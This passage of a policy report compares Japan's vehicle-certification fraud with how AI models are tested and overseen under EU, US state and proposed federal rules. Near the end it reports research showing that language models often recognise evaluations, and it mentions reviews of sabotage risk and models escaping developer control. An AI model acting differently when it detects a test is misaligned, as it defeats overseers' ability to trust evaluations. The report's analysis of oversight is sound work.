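In June 2023, before the committee had finished its work, Daihatsu moved the certification office out of the development division into a new quality division and separated the engineers who develop a car's performance from those who evaluate it. The committee approved, but saw a risk that the certification staff might lose touch with the engineers who need their advice, or that the change might exist only on paper while everyone went on helping cars to pass. The committee recommended separate reporting lines and workplaces.

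The ministry's correction order also told Daihatsu to base its schedules on the people and test cars available, and to get rid of a culture that discouraged staff from disagreeing with their superiors. Daihatsu submitted its plan on 9 February 2024, pledging to reform its management, its culture and the way it develops cars, according to MarkLines' *Daihatsu's actions on procedural irregularities in certification processes*. Toyota also began overseeing its subsidiary's approvals, as CBT News reported in *Toyota oversees Daihatsu model certification amid cheating scandal*. By January 2025, Daihatsu had 102 measures in place or under way and had rejoined a commercial-vehicle partnership that had expelled it, according to MarkLines' *CJPT, Japan approves Daihatsu's reinstatement*.

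After receiving its own correction order, Toyota admitted that management had not been involved enough in approval work. Its first progress report added that executives had been slow to make needed decisions, including what to do about ageing equipment. By August 2025, 137 development projects were following a new procedure in which managers review the approval schedule and the number of test cars at each stage. Toyota's fourth report, from September 2025, also describes in-house audits of approval work, outside audits of those audits, and a five-level qualification for testers. These changes all address causes the investigators found, but the report gives counts of activities, such as 45 management discussions of shop-floor problems, and not the number of errors or false entries the audits have found.

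The ministry and the makers' leaders now also meet in a council. The panel had proposed it partly so that makers could point out when new standards forced them into unrealistic schedules. Toyota Times' *Revisiting Japan's Certification System* (2025) presents the council as a way to make regulation work better for both sides.

The production-vehicle checks have been compulsory only since April 2026, so it is too early to judge them. Other parts of Japanese industry have had newer scandals. *Nidec investigation finds hundreds of quality control misconducts* (Youd, 2026) reports on one at a maker of electric motors, but that scandal concerns quality control, not type designation.

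## Which of these weaknesses do AI rules share, and where does the comparison fail?

AI rules share the main weakness of Japan's system, which is that companies produce the test evidence for their own products. They also lack its main safeguard, since none of the laws and bills described below requires official approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The comparison works less well for the tests themselves, because a crash test has a legal pass mark, while AI developers often choose their own. The comparison is this report's own, as no author appears to have made it before.

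### Who tests an AI model, and who can stop it?

The EU's AI Act relies on self-certification for most of the systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. Article 43 assigns these systems to a procedure called internal control, which Annex VI describes. The provider verifies that its quality management complies with the Act, compares its technical documentation with the legal requirements, and checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, and no outside body takes part. Biometric systems are the main exception, since their providers need an outside assessor unless they fully follow official standards.

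The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). AI in cars stays under the EU's vehicle laws. So the EU requires an authority to approve a new car, but for hiring software it will require only the provider's own statement that the software complies.

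General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate rules. The EU's code of practice for them, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. If a developer of the most powerful models signs the safety chapter, it writes its own safety framework, decides how much risk is acceptable, tests its models and reports to the European Commission's AI Office. The code also calls for outside evaluators, though a developer may go without them if it can't find anyone qualified or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

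California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must disclose how far outsiders took part in the assessments, but they don't have to involve any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Unlike both, Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, as IAPP's *A view from DC* notes.

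The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in committee. The bill would require a large developer to hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether the framework was good enough.

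The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. Daihatsu, by contrast, wrote its own certificates for its in-house tests. The Commerce Department could also order a further assessment to reproduce earlier findings, much as Japan's ministry retested Daihatsu's cars.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Developers would still not need permission to release a model, and they could publish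 their risk assessments on the day of release.

In October 2026, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been showing to members of Congress. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the draft's threshold for blocking a model also includes 50 people or $1 billion. However, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) notes that the court would have to weigh the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public.

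| Rule | Who tests | Who sees the evidence | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems | The provider | National authorities, on request | National authorities, once it is on the market |
| EU rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | The AI Office | The European Commission |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The developer | The public and state officials, mostly in summaries | Nobody, under these laws |
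| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The developer, with outside auditors and verifiers | The auditors and verifiers; the Commerce Department | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer and outside evaluators | The evaluators; the Commerce Department, if they find an imminent risk | A federal court |

### Do evaluators need a licence?

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department under Anthropic's draft bill. The developers they evaluate could pay them, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would not need a licence, and Hashim says they could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, wrote on X that such auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

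Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, wants the government to license competing verifiers and to revoke the licence of any whose work proves unreliable. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that licensing verifiers also spares legislators from writing detailed technical standards that would soon be out of date.

Bullock's worry applies to licensed verifiers too, though less strongly. Under the FRONTIER Act the developer would still choose its verifier, so the verifier would have a reason to please its clients. But the Commerce Department could revoke a verifier's licence if it lost its independence, departed from its approved plan or passed models that turned out to be inadequately protected. The bill also shields verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so a careless verifier would mainly risk losing its licence,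 and an unlicensed one with a similar shield would risk very little.

Anthropic told Politico that its draft contained "sensible policies", and Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and on models that escape their developer's control. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said after the criticism that it would revise the draft. The wording it called "not precise enough" was about overriding state laws, not about the licences.

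### Is the tested model the one people use?

Daihatsu cut notches into the door trim of its test cars, so the test was weak evidence about the trim in customers' cars. A milder mismatch between tested and released versions occurred in AI in April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model and advertised a second-place ranking on LMArena. On this leaderboard, people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version it released. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to TechCrunch's *Meta's vanilla Maverick AI model ranks below rivals on a popular chat benchmark* (2025).

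Meta had labelled the version it submitted to LMArena as experimental, though LMArena said the company should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena is a popularity ranking and no law required the test, so the submission was misleading advertising at worst, and nobody has established fraud. Outsiders could measure the gap between the submitted and released versions because Meta had published the released model for anyone to download. Most leading American models run only on their developers' servers, so outside testers have to trust that the version they test is the one customers will get.

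In principle, this problem is easier to solve for AI than for cars. A crash test destroys the car, but a developer can copy a model exactly, and an inspector could compare the digital fingerprints of the tested and released copies. The fingerprints would not cover the filters and instructions around the model, which also affect what it does. Developers also keep changing their models after release. The FRONTIER Act would require a new report after a "substantial modification", under criteria set by the Commerce Department. Like Japan's production-vehicle checks, these reports would come from the company itself.

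### Testing against a deadline

AI developers also test under pressure to launch. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to look for dangers in its latest models, down from months. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the testing. A former employee objected that OpenAI had run some safety tests on earlier versions of a model instead of the final one. OpenAI replied that the versions were basically identical, and that automated tests had made its evaluations faster.

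Both replies could be true. Daihatsu's testers ran short of cars as well as time, whereas AI testers can run thousands of automated tests at once on copies of a model. But automation helps least with dangers nobody has thought to test for, which people have to discover by experimenting. The report relied largely on anonymous accounts and described hurried tests, not false results.

Hurried tests led to false entries at Daihatsu. That doesn't show that OpenAI's testers made false entries too, but in both cases a company under commercial pressure decides how long the tests may take. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act sets a minimum time for testing, though the Commerce Department might be able to add one to its requirements for safety frameworks.

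### Who corrects a developer's own report?

Toyota announced that it had found all its irregularities, and weeks later government inspectors found more. The nearest AI parallel involves Anthropic, which publishes reports on the risks of its models and has let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, review some of them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR disputed whether the evidence supported the conclusion, whereas Toyota's staff had altered the evidence by replacing a photograph and changing a recorded speed.

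The next report, in August, said that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily check this estimate, because it depends on how fast the same research would have gone without AI, and the evidence is inside the company.

METR also had less power than Japan's inspectors, who could enter Toyota's premises without the company's consent, while METR saw only what Anthropic agreed to show. METR's review drew partly on material that Anthropic had not published, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of it. METR sometimes tells readers how much the redactions matter. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the redactions hid nothing important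 to its conclusions.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department see a verifier's unredacted report and supporting material on request, and decide whether the public version left out too much. The bill is less consistent about the yearly audits. One clause gives the department only a redacted report, while another requires developers to send it an unredacted copy of anything they redact before publication.

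Anthropic also disclosed in its August report a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Publishing the mistake counts in the company's favour, but an outside check might have found the gap sooner.

### Can employees speak up?

The exposure of Daihatsu's door-trim fraud and the Financial Times' account of OpenAI's testing both depended on insiders who went outside their companies. Employees in AI have had particular reasons to keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents let it cancel the shares of departing staff who refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported them.

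SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities, or to colleagues with the power to investigate. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may have to rely on general employment law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give whoever used it monthly updates on the investigation, whereas anonymous users of Daihatsu's hotline never learned the outcome.

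The EU's general whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act. The RAISE Act has no such protection of its own, and it is unclear whether the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would provide any. Section 113 of a June draft, then called the Great American AI Act, prohibited retaliation against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but the summary of the July bill from the Office of Rep. Trahan lists no such section. The July bill lets any member of the public, presumably including employees, report a serious incident confidentially to the Commerce Department, but confidentiality is of little use to someone whose employer can guess who made the report.

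### Where the comparison with cars fails

Crash tests have fixed limits, such as 42 millimetres of compression for a dummy's chest. AI has few such limits. The test in the FRONTIER Act is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent verifiers could easily reach different answers. The developer would set the thresholds at which a dangerous ability counts as a risk, subject to minimum requirements from the Commerce Department.

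An AI developer that misses its own safety target may be able to change the target openly. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly. Daihatsu could not have relaxed a certification limit because a rival had done so. A developer that can change its own threshold has less need to falsify a result, so the absence of known fraud in AI testing is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for cars.

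AI tests also go out of date faster than crash tests. A head-on crash test measures much the same thing every year, but AI models soon score so high on a given test that it no longer distinguishes safe models from dangerous ones. The blog post on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says this had happened to the company's best tests of whether its models could automate research.

A car detects a laboratory test only if somebody has programmed it to, as Volkswagen did, but a language model may recognise a test without anyone intending it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, against 0.92 for people. Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret when the model can recognise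 the test, even though recognising it doesn't necessarily make the model behave better. According to PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*, METR raised this concern in March 2026 when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

The lesson from Japan that officials should retest for themselves applies less well to AI. An honest examiner with full access can repeat a crash test and trust the result, but could run an AI safety test correctly and still not know how the model would behave in ordinary use.

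Japan also had a public laboratory with experienced examiners. AI has no equivalent of that size. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from Fathom, describes only "a few independent labs" at work. The FRONTIER Act would allow for the shortage by starting the duty to hire a verifier a year after the first suitable one received a licence. Government auditors would report annually on whether there were enough verifiers and whether they were independent.

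### Who should do the testing?

The EU's legislators argued in the AI Act's preamble that providers should generally assess their own systems, at least at first, because professional certifiers had little experience with AI's particular risks. The case for developer testing is stronger for the most advanced models, because the people who built a model usually know best how to draw out its abilities. Developers also have the computing power and can test during training, when a fault is easier to fix.

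OpenAI defends its shorter tests on grounds of speed. Independent testing can delay a release, which matters more in a field where a model may lead for only a few months. Developers are also concerned about confidentiality. Test results can contain trade secrets, and in biology or computer security an attacker could use them to work out what to try.

Supporters of independent testing include Fathom, King and AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing. AVERI's US policy director, Nat Purser, praised the FRONTIER Act's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement that Capitol Releases published. The Fathom opinion piece complains that the public depends almost entirely on what developers, who have billions in investment to justify, choose to disclose. Fathom and AVERI have an interest too, because they promote the kind of checking the bill would require, but that doesn't make the complaint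 wrong. Daihatsu's engineers knew more about their cars than any examiner, and they used that knowledge to decide which results to change.

The developers' expertise is therefore a good reason to have them run tests, but not to leave the results unchecked. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses their concern about secrecy by letting a developer require its yearly auditor to work on the premises and restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying. But an auditor who cannot keep any evidence may struggle to defend a disputed finding later. Speed is harder to reconcile with independence, because an outside tester who starts only when the model is finished will always add time. Giving testers regular access during development would reduce the delay.

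The test equipment would also have to be independent. Daihatsu's staff could swap a truck's crash data during a witnessed test because they controlled the measuring system. An AI evaluator who watches a developer run its own tests, or who can reach the model only through the developer's servers, is in a similar position to the witness of that test.
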